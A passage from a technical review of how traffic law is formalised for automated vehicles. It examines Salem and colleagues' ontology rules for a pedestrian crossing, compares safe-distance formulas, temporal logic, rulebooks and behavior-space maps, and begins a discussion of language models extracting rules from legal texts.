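Section 26 has clear conditions and a clear consequence, so it suits a first trial of the whole method. Salem and colleagues described two scenarios at a pedestrian crossing, wrote one set of rules for both and used a reasoner to find out what the car should do. The test involved no simulation or driving. The car stopped in one scenario, but in the other it drove on and hit the pedestrian.

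In both scenarios the car enters a T-junction from the left and has a marked crossing ahead of it. In scenario A, a pedestrian walks straight onto the stripes. In scenario B, the pedestrian crosses the road a little earlier, between the car and the stripes. The difference is one cell in the grid around the car. If the pedestrian comes from the right, the cells look like this:

```
scenario A
  two cells ahead:    -     stripes    pedestrian
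  one cell ahead:     -        -           -
  level with car:     -       car          -

scenario B
  two cells ahead:    -     stripes        -
  one cell ahead:     -        -       pedestrian
  level with car:     -       car          -
```

### The four rules

Salem and colleagues print four of their rules and call them a subset. Without the SWRL notation, they are:

```
(1) the stripes (sign 293) are two cells straight ahead
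      -> sign 293 is captured

(2) sign 293 is captured, sign 350 is captured,
    the car is near the crossing
      -> there is a valid crossing

(3) there is a valid crossing,
    a pedestrian is near the crossing
      -> a pedestrian intends to cross

(4) a pedestrian intends to cross
      -> keep the lane and stop
```

Rule 2 oddly makes a crossing's validity depend on whether a car is near it. A lawyer would probably object, because a nearby car does not make a crossing valid. At this point, the developers need to establish that the crossing matters to this car. Combining validity and relevance in one fact does no harm in these scenarios, but another team could not safely reuse that fact.

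In rule 3 the developers interpret the law, which they would not have needed to do under an older version. *Zebrastreifen* (Rudolph and Stimpel, 2025), a guide from the German pedestrians' association FUSS, traces how the priority developed. From 1956, pedestrians had priority if they were on the crossing before the vehicle reached it, a condition that a developer could express by position alone. Since 1964, they have had priority if they recognisably want to cross. The car therefore has to stop for some people who are still on the pavement, and the developers have to decide which ones.

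Rule 4 goes directly from what the pedestrian wants to what the car does. The list of classes in the 2024 paper also includes a fact for the step in between, the car's duty to yield by stopping, but none of the four rules uses it.

### Why the car stops in scenario A

The reasoner starts with the objects in the cells and applies the rules until they produce no new facts. The table shows the results for both scenarios, and for scenario B again after Salem and colleagues repaired the rules.

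| Fact or maneuver | Derived by | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario B, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 293 captured | Rule 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Sign 350 captured | no printed rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Car near the crossing | no printed rule | yes | yes | yes |
| Valid crossing | Rule 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Pedestrian near the crossing | no printed rule | yes | not derived | no longer needed |
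| Intention to cross | Rule 3 | yes | not derived | yes |
| Keep the lane and stop | Rule 4 | yes | not derived | yes |

In scenario A, the pedestrian is in the cell beside the stripes and therefore near the crossing. This satisfies rule 3, and rule 4 then yields the stop. Salem and colleagues report that the reasoner derives only one maneuver option, stopping in the zone before the crossing.

A reader cannot reproduce this from the four rules alone, because three of the facts appear in them only as conditions. The developers either entered these facts by hand or derived them with some of the unpublished rules. One of the three, that the pedestrian is near, is the only fact that distinguishes the two scenarios.

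### Why the car hits the pedestrian in scenario B

The road is the same in scenario B, so the reasoner again derives a valid crossing. But the pedestrian's cell is not beside the stripes, so the reasoner does not derive that a pedestrian is near the crossing, and rules 3 and 4 never apply. Salem and colleagues report that the car keeps its lane and its desired speed, which leads to contact with the pedestrian. They inferred the contact from the scene, since the scenario contains no speeds or distances. The inference is reasonable because the pedestrian walks into the car's path and nothing makes the car slow down.

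The legal opinion behind the rules had reached the opposite result. It describes the pedestrian as near the crossing in both scenarios and concludes that the car must stop in both. The grid defines "near" more narrowly, so the rules no longer matched the analysis the developers had based them on. Westhofen and colleagues warn of such mismatches between lawyers and engineers, but this one arose within a single small team.

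The reasoner could not detect the error because the rules don't contradict each other in either scenario. Salem and colleagues had already confirmed that the specification was consistent. Somebody had to look at the result for scenario B and notice that it was wrong.

### Does the reasoner derive that the car may drive on?

None of the four rules can produce "drive on" as a maneuver. In scenario B they produce no maneuver, but that does not give the car permission to continue. Under the open-world assumption, the missing fact about nearness does not mean that nobody is near, let alone that the car may keep its speed.

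An unpublished rule might supply the missing conclusion, but the reported results limit what that rule could be. If it made the car follow its desired speed whenever its mission is to follow the road, it would also apply in scenario A. The reasoner would then derive both stopping and driving on, but Salem and colleagues report stopping as the only option there.

Salem and colleagues write that driving on may still be valid where the pedestrian has no noticeable intention to cross. But if the rule instead applied only when nobody intends to cross, the developers would need that condition as a separate fact, and it would be false in scenario B, since the pedestrian does cross.

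It seems most likely that the developers added the default themselves when they read the output. They describe the car's two options as staying in its current maneuver or stopping, so if the reasoner derives no stop, the car continues. Beck and colleagues' model uses this convention, which is convenient for discussing an example but treats missing information as a "no".

The default also hides the gap that an empty result would have revealed. To keep the gap visible, the developers could write a rule of this kind:

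```
nobody is on the road or the pavement between the car
and the far side of the crossing
  -> keep the lane and follow the desired speed
```

In scenario B, neither this condition nor the conditions for stopping would hold, so the reasoner would return no maneuver and the developers would know they had more work to do.

### The repair and its price

Salem and colleagues repaired the rules by dropping the pedestrian's exact location. Rule 3 now requires only that a pedestrian is at some position. With fewer conditions, the rule still applies wherever the old one did, so the car still stops in scenario A and now also stops in scenario B.

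They consider the change legally sensible because German courts have in some cases allowed pedestrians to cross without using the markings. They cite a 2022 work by Beck and Junker but name no decision, which is a weakness in a paper about traceability because a reader cannot check how far from the markings the pedestrians were.

The distance matters because, according to Rudolph and Stimpel, crossings are the only places on the carriageway where people on foot always have priority. Section 25 of the StVO requires pedestrians who cross at a junction to use the crossing if there is one. The pedestrian in scenario B may therefore have no priority under section 26. The car must still stop, but for another reason, such as the general duty not to injure people. Stricter duties also apply whether or not there is a crossing. Section 3(2a), in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz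 und für Verbraucherschutz, requires drivers to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, especially by slowing down and being ready to brake. A developer who traced the repaired rule back to its source would find only section 26.

An Austrian ruling does give a distance. According to JUSLINE's *RS OGH 2002/2/28 2Ob169/01v, 2Ob187/04w* (2002), the supreme court decided that somebody who crossed 1.5 metres from the stripes was still within the area controlled by the crossing's traffic lights. The court made this depend on visibility and traffic. From the approaching driver's point of view, that pedestrian was beyond the stripes, whereas the pedestrian in scenario B is in front of the stripes, where the driver has less room to stop, so even an Austrian developer would need a further decision for scenario B.

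The drawback of the repair, as Salem and colleagues acknowledge, is that the car now stops for every pedestrian on the pavement close to a crossing. The law does not require this. In Germany, a wish to cross is recognisable if it is objectively apparent from the person's behaviour as a whole, and someone walking along the pavement parallel to the road does not show such a wish.

Taken literally, the new condition is even broader. It also covers a person on the pavement behind the car and a person who has just crossed and is walking away, because both are at some position. If the developers applied the rules again to the next scene, the car would have to wait until there were no pedestrians left in it, which could take hours outside a busy railway station.

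Salem and colleagues suggest adding further conditions, such as the pedestrian's posture. A smaller fix would be to include diagonal cells in "near", since the pedestrian in scenario B of the grid shown earlier is diagonally next to the stripes. The reasoner would then derive a stop in both scenarios, without counting people behind the car. This would still not settle how many metres a cell covers, so the question the courts have to answer would remain open.

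Neither repair specifies where the car should stop. In scenario A it should stop in the cell before the crossing, but in scenario B the pedestrian is walking through that cell. The derived option is "keep the lane and stop" in both cases, so a car that ran over the pedestrian and then stopped at the crossing would have performed the specified maneuver.

### The same people set the test and marked it

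The trial shows that a team can follow the procedure from a legal provision to a derived maneuver. The written record also helped in one case. After scenario B went wrong, the developers could trace the missing stop to the missing intention, and from there to the assumption about nearness, which they then changed.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the method finds faults. Salem and colleagues chose both scenarios, wrote the rules, knew from their legal opinion that the car should stop, and judged the result. They discovered the fault by trying a second scenario. A team with its rules in ordinary prose could have done the same, since "stop if a pedestrian is beside the stripes" clearly doesn't cover a pedestrian a few metres in front of the stripes.

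They argue that the fault would have been hard to find with an earlier method by Meyer and colleagues, which summarises the operating conditions together with the maneuver. That may be true, but they don't report trying that method on the same scenarios.

The blue sign is not always required, so a third scenario without it would have exposed another fault. If we remove the sign from scenario A, the reasoner does not derive a stop, even though the pedestrian is stepping onto the stripes. The repair doesn't help, because it changed only the condition about the pedestrian.

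In a more demanding trial, someone outside the team would choose the scenarios and write down the expected maneuvers beforehand. One group could then work with the ontology and another with prose, and the organisers could count the faults each group found and measure how long it took to correct them.

### Drawing the rules for lawyers and engineers

For the trial, lawyers and systems engineers also had to understand what the ontology contained, and few of them read SWRL. Salem and colleagues therefore drew the rules in two ways.

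For the lawyers they used a Causal Behavior Graph. Each node is a fact, and an arrow leads from each condition to what follows from it. The graph is acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. For the four printed rules it has this form:

```
sign 293 captured --+
sign 350 captured --+--> valid crossing ------------+
car near crossing --+                               |

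+--> intention --> keep lane
             pedestrian near crossing --------------+    to cross      and stop
```

In their experience, the engineers could show the lawyers what they had specified, and the discussion brought out more facts and rules for the ontology. They do not say how many lawyers took part, and one author is a lawyer, so other legal departments may find the graphs harder to use.

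The graph is readable because it leaves out the objects and the cells, but this omission would have hidden the fault in scenario B. A lawyer reading the graph would see "pedestrian near crossing" and agree, taking "near" in the sense used in the legal opinion, while the reasoner used the narrower meaning from the grid.

Plain arrows also do not distinguish "and" from "or". All three facts on the left are necessary for a valid crossing, but the graph would look the same if any one of them were enough. Because the graph has no loops, it cannot show that the pedestrian's behaviour depends on the car's, for example when someone steps back because the car isn't slowing down.

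Salem and colleagues converted the specification into a sequence diagram for the systems engineers, using SysML (Systems Modeling Language), a language for planning complex products. Each object in a sequence diagram has a vertical line, and arrows between the lines stand for messages. Here the objects come from the operational domain ontology and the messages are facts. For example, an arrow from the stripes to the car stands for "sign 293 captured". If a fact follows from other facts, as "valid crossing" does, the arrow starts and ends at the car's line.

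The engineers must turn the specified behaviour into technical requirements and say whether the car can perform it. A SysML model helps because they can link a fact to the part of the vehicle that must establish it, for example "sign 293 captured" to a camera. Salem and colleagues say the diagram loses the visual information about which fact causes which. For example, "valid crossing" and "intention to cross" appear only as two arrows on the same line.

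The diagram may also mislead people about time. All the facts belong to a single scene, so the rules don't put them in any order, but people normally read a sequence diagram from top to bottom as a series of events. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the car must recognise the stripes before the blue sign.

### The earlier trial in 2022

Salem and colleagues had already tried the method at a T-junction in their German paper, with a different pair of scenarios. In both, a pedestrian walks towards the crossing from the south. In one, the automated car has a clear view of the area from which pedestrians step onto the crossing. In the other, a parked car hides this area until the automated car reaches the point where it would stop.

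They divided the junction into zones that are fixed to the road and named them after colours. The car slows down in blue 2 and stops in blue 1. The crossing is in red, and pedestrians enter it from green 1. In shortened form, the rules were:

```
(1) sign 293 and sign 350 are present
      -> the crossing is valid
(2) a person is in green 1
      -> the person recognisably wants to use the crossing
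(3) the crossing is in the car's path and the person wants to use it
      -> the car has to let the person cross
(4) rules 1, 2 and 3 apply
      -> stop in blue 1
```

For the scenario with a clear view, the reasoner derived that the car stops in blue 1. These rules are better than the later ones in some ways. They use the same variable for the pedestrian across conditions, so the reasoner cannot combine one person's position with another person's wish. The conclusion includes the place where the car stops. The crossing's relevance to the car is a separate condition rather than part of the crossing's validity. However, the developers assumed that the car had recognised the signs, while the 2024 rules derive recognition of the stripes.

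The SWRL versions don't quite match the German sentences. The sentence for rule 2 says that the person wants to use the crossing, but the coded rule concludes only that the person is standing in the zone. The wish first appears in the code for rule 3, weakened to "may want to pass". The duty to let the person cross is missing from the code. A lawyer's approval of the four sentences would therefore not extend to the rules the reasoner used.

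The developers had built the ontology from the scenario with the clear view, so it is not surprising that the rules worked there. They had not considered the parked car while collecting their concepts. When they turned to the scenario with the parked car, they found that neither the classes nor the rules covered a hidden area, although their drawing of the zones included one, called grey 1.

Salem and colleagues do not report a maneuver for this scenario. Under the rules as printed, the result would depend on what the developer entered. If the developer places the pedestrian in green 1, the reasoner derives a stop, because no rule requires that the car can see that zone. Stopping is right, but the car could not have detected the pedestrian who justifies it. If the developer leaves the pedestrian out because the car cannot see anyone, the reasoner derives no stop.

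A careful driver would approach the parked car slowly enough to stop if somebody stepped out from behind it, but none of the rules requires this. Salem and colleagues concluded that every scenario needs its own legal analysis. The 2024 trial has no parked car, and its four published rules still do not cover a pedestrian the automated vehicle cannot see.

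## How do other formalisations of traffic rules compare?

Salem and colleagues write every rule for a single scene and must settle exceptions and conflicts by hand before the reasoner can use the rules. Other groups use notations that can express time, rank rules or attach a rule to a stretch of road. Most of them started with motorways, where nearly everyone formalises the duty to keep a safe distance. Anyone who wants a program to check this must define a safe distance and decide when the word "generally" in section 4 of the StVO allows a shorter one. They must also decide what the car should do if it cannot obey this rule and another at once.

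### How far is far enough?

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff wanted to establish which vehicle was responsible after a collision. They reasoned that nobody could blame an automated vehicle that had demonstrably obeyed every traffic rule, so they needed rules that a program could check against the vehicle's black box recording. They took the rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries have ratified, and wrote them in higher-order logic using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In higher-order logic, a variable can stand for a function or a set as well as a single object, so a formula can refer to a vehicle's speed over a whole journey.

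They considered Horn clauses, the form that SWRL rules have, but rejected them because, they argued, somebody would have to supply facts such as "the car is overtaking" ready-made. They wanted to define overtaking in terms of positions and speeds. They also rejected deontic logic, which has special symbols for "must" and "may", because they thought it more suitable for deriving one legal statement from others than for giving engineers a specification.

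For the safe distance, they imagine that both cars brake at the same moment and equally hard. The distance is safe if there is still a gap when both have stopped:

```
gap + (v_ahead - v_ego) · t_stop  >  0
```

Here t_stop is the time until both cars are stationary. If both cars are travelling at the same speed, the second term is zero and any gap counts as safe, even ten centimetres at 130 km/h on the motorway. Rizaldi and Althoff state both assumptions in footnotes and add that in reality there must be a delay between the two cars' braking.

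The printed formula also has an unacknowledged mistake. Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, and both brake at 10 m/s². The front car stops after 2 seconds and 20 metres, and the ego vehicle after 3 seconds and 45 metres, so a gap of just over 25 metres is enough. The formula requires more than 30 metres, because it treats the front car as if it were reversing during the third second. This makes the rule too strict, which is safer than being too lenient. Isabelle cannot find such a mistake unaided, because it checks whether conclusions follow from the definitions, and here the definition is wrong.

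Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, added a reaction time. They also gave names to two jobs that people easily confuse. Codification turns a legal sentence into a formula in which "safe distance" is just a name, and concretisation says what that name stands for in metres and seconds. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, concretise it like this:

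```
d_safe = v_ego² / (2·a_ego)  -  v_ahead² / (2·a_ahead)  +  v_ego · t_reaction
```

The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, where a_ego is the hardest it can brake. The second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the ego vehicle travels before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues use a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, while *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses 1 second. The table shows how such choices affect two cars both travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s).

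| Assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Equal braking, no reaction time (Rizaldi and Althoff) | anything above 0 m |
| Braking at 10 m/s² (ego) and 10.5 m/s² (ahead), 0.3 s (Maierhofer and colleagues) | 11 m |
| The same braking, with the 1 s of Esterle and colleagues | 32 m |
| German rule of thumb: half the speedometer reading, in metres | 54 m |

The result depends just as much on how hard the ego vehicle can brake. If it could brake at only 7 m/s², the figure in the second row would rise from 11 to 30 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues list their values as "user-defined parameters" and give no source for them.

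*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that Maierhofer and colleagues drew on the rule of thumb in the last row. Their paper doesn't mention the rule, which at this speed would require almost five times the distance their formula does. Other researchers have adopted the formula, including in *SanDRA* (2025), which uses it to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. The reaction time chosen there therefore affects which decisions count as lawful.

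### Three seconds after a cut-in

Even with an agreed minimum distance, a driver can end up too close through no fault of their own when another vehicle pulls into the gap. The driver can hardly be expected to restore the distance instantly. A rule about a single scene cannot allow a few seconds to do so, because a scene contains no information about earlier moments.

Temporal logic can, because its formulas refer to a sequence of moments. Maierhofer and colleagues use metric temporal logic, in which a time limit can follow an operator. With their value of three seconds filled in, the safe-distance rule is:

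```
G( in_same_lane(ego, o)  ∧  in_front_of(ego, o)
   ∧  ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut_in(o, ego)  ∧  P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) )
   ⇒  keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | At every moment until the end of the recording |
| ego, o | The automated vehicle and one other vehicle (the program checks the rule for every vehicle in sensor range) |
| in_same_lane(ego, o) | The two vehicles share a lane |
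| in_front_of(ego, o) | The rear of o is ahead of the front of the ego vehicle |
| ∧, ¬ | "And", "not" |
| O[0, 3 s] | At least once in the last three seconds |
| cut_in(o, ego) | o is moving across into the ego vehicle's lane |
| P | At the previous moment |
| ⇒ | If everything before the arrow holds, what follows must hold too |
| keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) | The gap is larger than d_safe |

The inner bracket combines "o is cutting in now" with "o was not cutting in a moment ago", so it is true only at the instant a cut-in begins. The whole formula means that the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began to cut in within the last three seconds.

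The exception covers only cut-ins by other vehicles, so the ego vehicle gets no grace period if it changes lanes itself and ends up too close to another vehicle. During the three-second grace period the formula requires nothing, so a car that accelerated towards the vehicle in front would still satisfy it, and another rule has to forbid that.

Expressing the three seconds requires a temporal logic that can handle durations. *TR2MTL* (2024) points out that linear temporal logic is unsuitable for this, while metric and signal temporal logic can do it. Esterle and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which is sufficient for the order of events. For example, they describe passing on the right as being behind a vehicle, then to its right, then in front of it. The same operators can also describe test scenarios. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024),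 formulas for rules mostly use "always", while formulas for dangerous scenarios mostly use "eventually" and "until".

A program can evaluate such formulas on recorded traffic. To apply Salem and colleagues' rules, it would first need a way to turn the recording into cells and facts. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mainly in drone recordings of German motorways. About 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit, and 37 per cent obeyed all the rules tested. The required gap is only 11 metres when both cars are doing 108 km/h, but it rises to 29 metres when the car behind is doing 126 km/h. Some of the drivers who broke the safe-distance rule may therefore have been closing in before they overtook.

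In the same test, every vehicle was rated as obeying the rules against stopping and reversing and the rule on forming an emergency lane. None of the recordings contained a violation of these rules, so the results show that the formulas produce no false alarms there, but not that they would detect an offence.

Esterle and colleagues found that drivers were too close about 8 per cent of the time in a German recording and about 4 per cent of the time in a Chinese one. These figures can't be compared with the 63 per cent, which is a share of vehicles rather than of time. A high violation rate can also mean that the formula is wrong, and Esterle and colleagues would suspect an error if the rate approached 100 per cent.

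### What "generally" leaves open

The cut-in is one exception to the safe-distance rule, and the formula includes it as a negated condition. Esterle and colleagues treat exceptions this way systematically. They split each rule into a premise and a conclusion, list the exceptions, and add their negations to the premise. A developer has to do much the same in SWRL.

For the safe distance, however, their list of exceptions is empty. They quote the regulation in English, including the words "as a rule", but the premise in their formula is "true", so a driver breaks the rule the instant somebody cuts in. Two other teams interpret "as a rule" differently. Maierhofer and colleagues allow for the cut-in only. The team at the German Aerospace Center that described the congruence problem considered convoys and cars moving off in a queue, and left a gap between "certainly obeyed" and "certainly violated".

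Rizaldi and Althoff made a more deliberate choice to depart from the convention's text on ambulances and other priority vehicles. In their summary, the convention exempts these vehicles from every rule except the duty not to cause damage. Rizaldi and Althoff exempt them from keeping to the right but not from keeping a safe distance, explaining that an ambulance that drives too close could cause a collision.

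Negated exceptions are easy to get wrong. "Except for priority vehicles or when overtaking" means that the rule applies when the car is not a priority vehicle *and* is not overtaking. Rizaldi and Althoff's printed formula has "or" in that place. Taken literally, it forbids ordinary cars to leave the right-hand lane even to overtake, and lets an ambulance do so only while overtaking. Esterle and colleagues' ban on passing on the right lacks a pair of brackets:

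```
printed:   not a special lane  ∧  not dense traffic  ∧  not built-up  ∨  motorway
intended:  not a special lane  ∧  not dense traffic  ∧  (not built-up  ∨  motorway)
```

Since "and" normally binds more tightly than "or", the printed version applies on every motorway, even in a traffic jam, where the StVO allows drivers to pass on the right. The ordinary-language sentence is correct in both papers, so a reader can see what the formula should have been, which would be much harder for a lawyer who received only the formula.

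Manas and colleagues describe an alternative to packing everything into the premise. The work, by Manas and Paschke, keeps a base rule, such as not crossing a solid line, separate from a layer of exceptions, such as carefully passing a stalled vehicle. The program can then report that a car broke the base rule and that an exception justified it, which is more useful to an investigator than a formula that only evaluates to true.

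### When the car cannot obey both rules

In Rizaldi and Althoff's approach, a recorded drive complies if it satisfies every rule. If two rules conflict, the result is "violated" whatever the car does. Maierhofer and colleagues resolve one such conflict by hand. They forbid abrupt braking without a reason, but being too close to the vehicle ahead counts as a reason.

Esterle and colleagues found a conflict in the StVO. Where a lane ends, the zip rule requires drivers in the continuing lane to let the others in one by one. On a motorway, however, traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way over traffic that joins it. The StVO doesn't call one rule an exception to the other. According to court decisions that they cite, drivers whose lane ends may not force their way in, and the two drivers often share the blame for a collision. Esterle and colleagues avoided the conflict by formalising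 the zip rule and leaving the right of way for later.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, start from the assumption that a car will sometimes have to break a rule. They worked at nuTonomy, a company that developed self-driving cars. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible course of events a score of zero or more. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. Their speed-limit rule, for example, measures how long the car is above 45 km/h, and a stricter version multiplies this by how far it exceeds the limit. Their examples don't include a safe-distance rule, but a developer could write one on the same pattern:

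```
r(x) = (time for which the gap is below d_safe) × (largest shortfall in metres)
```

The score distinguishes a car that is a metre too close for one second from a car that tailgates for ten minutes, whereas Maierhofer and colleagues' formula is false in both cases. Scoring needs no special operators for time, because each score covers the whole course of events.

The rulebook also ranks the rules, though it need not rank every pair. Let x and y be two courses of events. Then x is at least as good as y if the following holds:

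```
for every rule on which x scores worse than y,
there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better than y
```

A solid line and an obstacle in the car's lane together led to a contradiction in OWL. In Censi and colleagues' version of this case, the car is going too fast to stop. Avoiding collisions ranks above not crossing the line, so the car crosses it. For the case where a vehicle is coming the other way, they split the collision rule in two and rank avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault above avoiding other collisions. The car then stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

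In another example, the car can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past inside its lane with little clearance, or cross the lane boundary with plenty. Getting past ranks highest, so stopping is the worst option. If nobody has ranked clearance against staying in the lane, the rulebook ranks neither way of passing above the other, and the motion planner may choose either. Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, but it disappears if a developer later ranks the two rules.

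Adding a ranking, merging two rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule below all the others provably preserves every strict preference the rulebook already expressed. A company could therefore write one international rulebook and adapt it to each country. But if a country introduced an important new safety rule, that rule would need to go near the top, where the guarantee does not apply.

A complete ranking also lets a tiny improvement on a higher rule outweigh any loss on a lower one. If safe distance ranks above comfort, a car that is slightly too close will brake as hard as it can. Developers can avoid this by giving the two rules equal rank and combining them in a weighted sum, but then somebody has to justify the weights.

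Salem and colleagues object that any ranking depends on assumptions about the context, which the developers need to document. The obstacle example supports this objection. Ranking "get past" above "stay in the lane" means that the car would cross the line rather than wait, and Censi and colleagues cite no law for this, though they do say that their examples are simplified. For a similar scene, Salem and colleagues at least name the provision on necessity.

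### Rules that belong to a place

The safe-distance rule applies wherever the car is. A stop sign applies at one junction, and it makes sense to store that duty in a map. The Behavior-Semantic Scenery Description does this by dividing the road into "behavior spaces", usually sections of a lane within which the duties don't change. Lippert and Winner, in *Capability-Based Routes for Development, Testing and Operation of Safe Automated Vehicles*, explain it with a right turn at a T-junction in Darmstadt:

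```
Speed        at most 30 km/h
Boundary     stop before entering; do not leave at the sides
Reservation  give priority to motor vehicles and cyclists
             from two other behavior spaces
Overtake     allowed
```

Every behavior space has these four attributes. A pedestrian crossing could have its own space with a reservation for pedestrians. The reservation is in the map whether or not anybody is there, so the developer doesn't have to describe a scene first. Salem and colleagues consider this a limitation because the approach leaves out the behaviour of other road users.

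The description cannot express the safe distance, because the map contains only local requirements, which depend on the place. Lippert and Winner distinguish these from global requirements such as avoiding collisions, and keeping a distance from a moving vehicle is clearly global. The map also does not represent time, and it gives an order of events only when somebody plans a route and joins the spaces along it, for example "stop, then give priority, then turn". An exception that depends on the place is easy to include by making the section where it applies a separate space, but the map cannot include an exception for a vehicle that has just cut in.

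Lippert and Winner use the map to decide where an automated vehicle may drive. The vehicle may enter a behavior space only if tests have shown that it has the necessary capabilities. The four attributes are not enough to determine these capabilities, because two junctions can have the same priority rules but roads that meet at different angles, so the car has to look in different directions. They therefore add geometry, speed limits, and areas where plants, walls or buildings block the view. These additions cover part of what was missing from the rules for the pedestrian crossing, but not a parked van, which isn't part of the fixed scenery.

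### Rules that a lawyer can read

All these notations except the map require some mathematics. Irvine and colleagues, as Salem and colleagues report, instead propose a structured language for the rules of the road, as an intermediate step between ordinary prose and code. The safe-distance rule might look like this in such a language (the wording is invented):

```
WHEN    another vehicle is ahead in the same lane
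UNLESS  it began to cut in less than 3 seconds ago
THEN    keep at least the safe distance
```

A lawyer can compare this with section 4 line by line and ask where the three seconds come from. The exception has its own line, so nobody has to negate it. But "safe distance" is still only a name, and a program cannot check the rule until somebody defines it concretely. According to Salem and colleagues, Irvine and colleagues themselves see room for formal, machine-readable representations to further support the specification.

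Manas and colleagues describe methods in which legal experts write rules in restricted English and a program translates them into metric temporal logic in fixed steps. The same text always produces the same formula, and missing brackets like those in the previous examples would be less likely. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (in a volume edited by Borges and colleagues) propose trees of yes-or-no questions, because lawyers need a lot of time to understand logical formulas. The order of the questions shows which rule to consider first. Their example is inheritance law, but the format would also suit traffic questions such as "Is there a vehicle ahead?" and "Did it just cut in?"

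Formal rules can also limit the scenarios that a program generates for testing, as da Costa and colleagues propose. The exceptions matter here too. A generator that enforced the safe-distance rule would remove scenes in which the ego vehicle chooses to tailgate. Without an exception for cut-ins, it would also remove scenes just after another car has pulled in ahead, which testers need most.

### Do the formulas hide their assumptions?

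Salem and colleagues criticise Rizaldi, Maierhofer, Westhofen and their co-authors for translating the StVO directly into logic. Their engineering objection is that turning a deliberately vague rule into mathematics requires assumptions, some of them numerical. These assumptions depend on the scenario and end up inside the formula, where a reader cannot trace them. ISO 21448 requires traceability, so a safety engineer could not rely on such a catalogue of rules.

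The criticised papers document more than this suggests. Maierhofer and colleagues cite the section of the StVO for each rule and, for most of them, the paragraph of a legal commentary or the article of the Vienna Convention. They also write out each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers can judge it before they see a formula. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, one of whom is a legal scholar, cite commentaries for their interpretation of the overtaking rule. Drivers who overtake must not endanger anyone behind them, but the commentaries allow the driver behind to slow down if this is safe, so the paper formalises "not endangered" as keeping a safe distance.

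A later formalisation is good evidence that readers can trace these interpretations and dispute them. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues require a car to return to the right-hand lane as soon as the distance is large enough. Esterle and colleagues noted that the StVO has several exceptions to keeping right, and required only that the car not return any earlier. They also replaced the earlier definition of overtaking, which required a car to change lanes, pass and return. They cited a 1968 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for criminal and civil cases, under which passing is enough.

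The charge is more convincing for numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues give a three-second grace period after a cut-in, a reaction time and braking values, but don't explain why they chose them. They cite section 4 and the Vienna Convention for their rule, but neither contains that grace period. Esterle and colleagues, whom Salem and colleagues don't mention in this context, drop the words "as a rule" without comment and leave it to future work to have legal experts verify their analysis.

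None of these papers stores its reasons in a form that a program can search, so nobody could ask for all the formulas that depend on a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Salem and colleagues' method has the same weakness because its interpretations are in prose. Its advantage is that developers have to write down the assumptions for each scenario as a separate step, rather than only when they think of it. Their task was also easier because their rules contain no distances or times. A specification of the safe distance would need the same unexplained numbers or would have to leave "far enough" undefined.

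### Combining the approaches

Manas and colleagues find that most work formalises only a subset of traffic law, such as motorway driving or basic traffic signals, and they describe encoding a whole traffic code and keeping it up to date as daunting. The subsets are growing. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, covers junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither. Manas and colleagues also doubt that formal rules are enough on their own, and expect developers to increasingly combine them with methods that learn from data.

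Some of the formal approaches could be combined. A map of behavior spaces could supply the duties that depend on the place, temporal logic could express those that apply everywhere, and a rulebook could rank them all. Censi and colleagues allow developers to define rules in temporal logic, and signal temporal logic can measure how badly a car breaks a rule, which is the kind of score a rulebook needs. The ontology could contain an entry for each ranking and each number, with its source and the formulas that depend on it.

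An ontology could also supply the facts for the temporal formulas. In Maierhofer and colleagues' system, one program determines at each moment whether statements such as "o is in front" are true, and another uses the results to evaluate the formula. A reasoner could decide the statements that depend on definitions, such as whether a tram counts as a vehicle or a marked strip as a lane, and leave the geometry and braking distances to ordinary code. This would allow the ontology to be used with rules about time without changing OWL.

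Every statement in the formula must be "true" or "false", but a reasoner under the open-world assumption may return "unknown". If the reasoner cannot establish whether the vehicle ahead has just cut in, treating this as "false" makes the rule stricter, because the ego vehicle loses its three seconds. But if the reasoner cannot establish whether there is a vehicle ahead at all, treating that as "false" removes the duty to keep a distance. The developers would have to choose a safe default for each statement and record why they chose it.

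## Can language models extract the rules from legal texts?

People wrote nearly all the rules described so far by hand, and this labour is the main drawback of the ontology approach. A developer who wants to sell the same car in Britain has to start again with the Highway Code. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can turn a provision into a formal rule in seconds. But a rule in a behaviour specification has to be correct, and people must be able to trace it to the provision and the interpretation it is based on.

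### Matching provisions to scenes by tags

Before translating a provision, a developer has to know when it applies. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models judge this badly when they receive the scene as ordinary text. For a scene with roadworks, a model may retrieve a general speed limit instead of the special rules for work zones.

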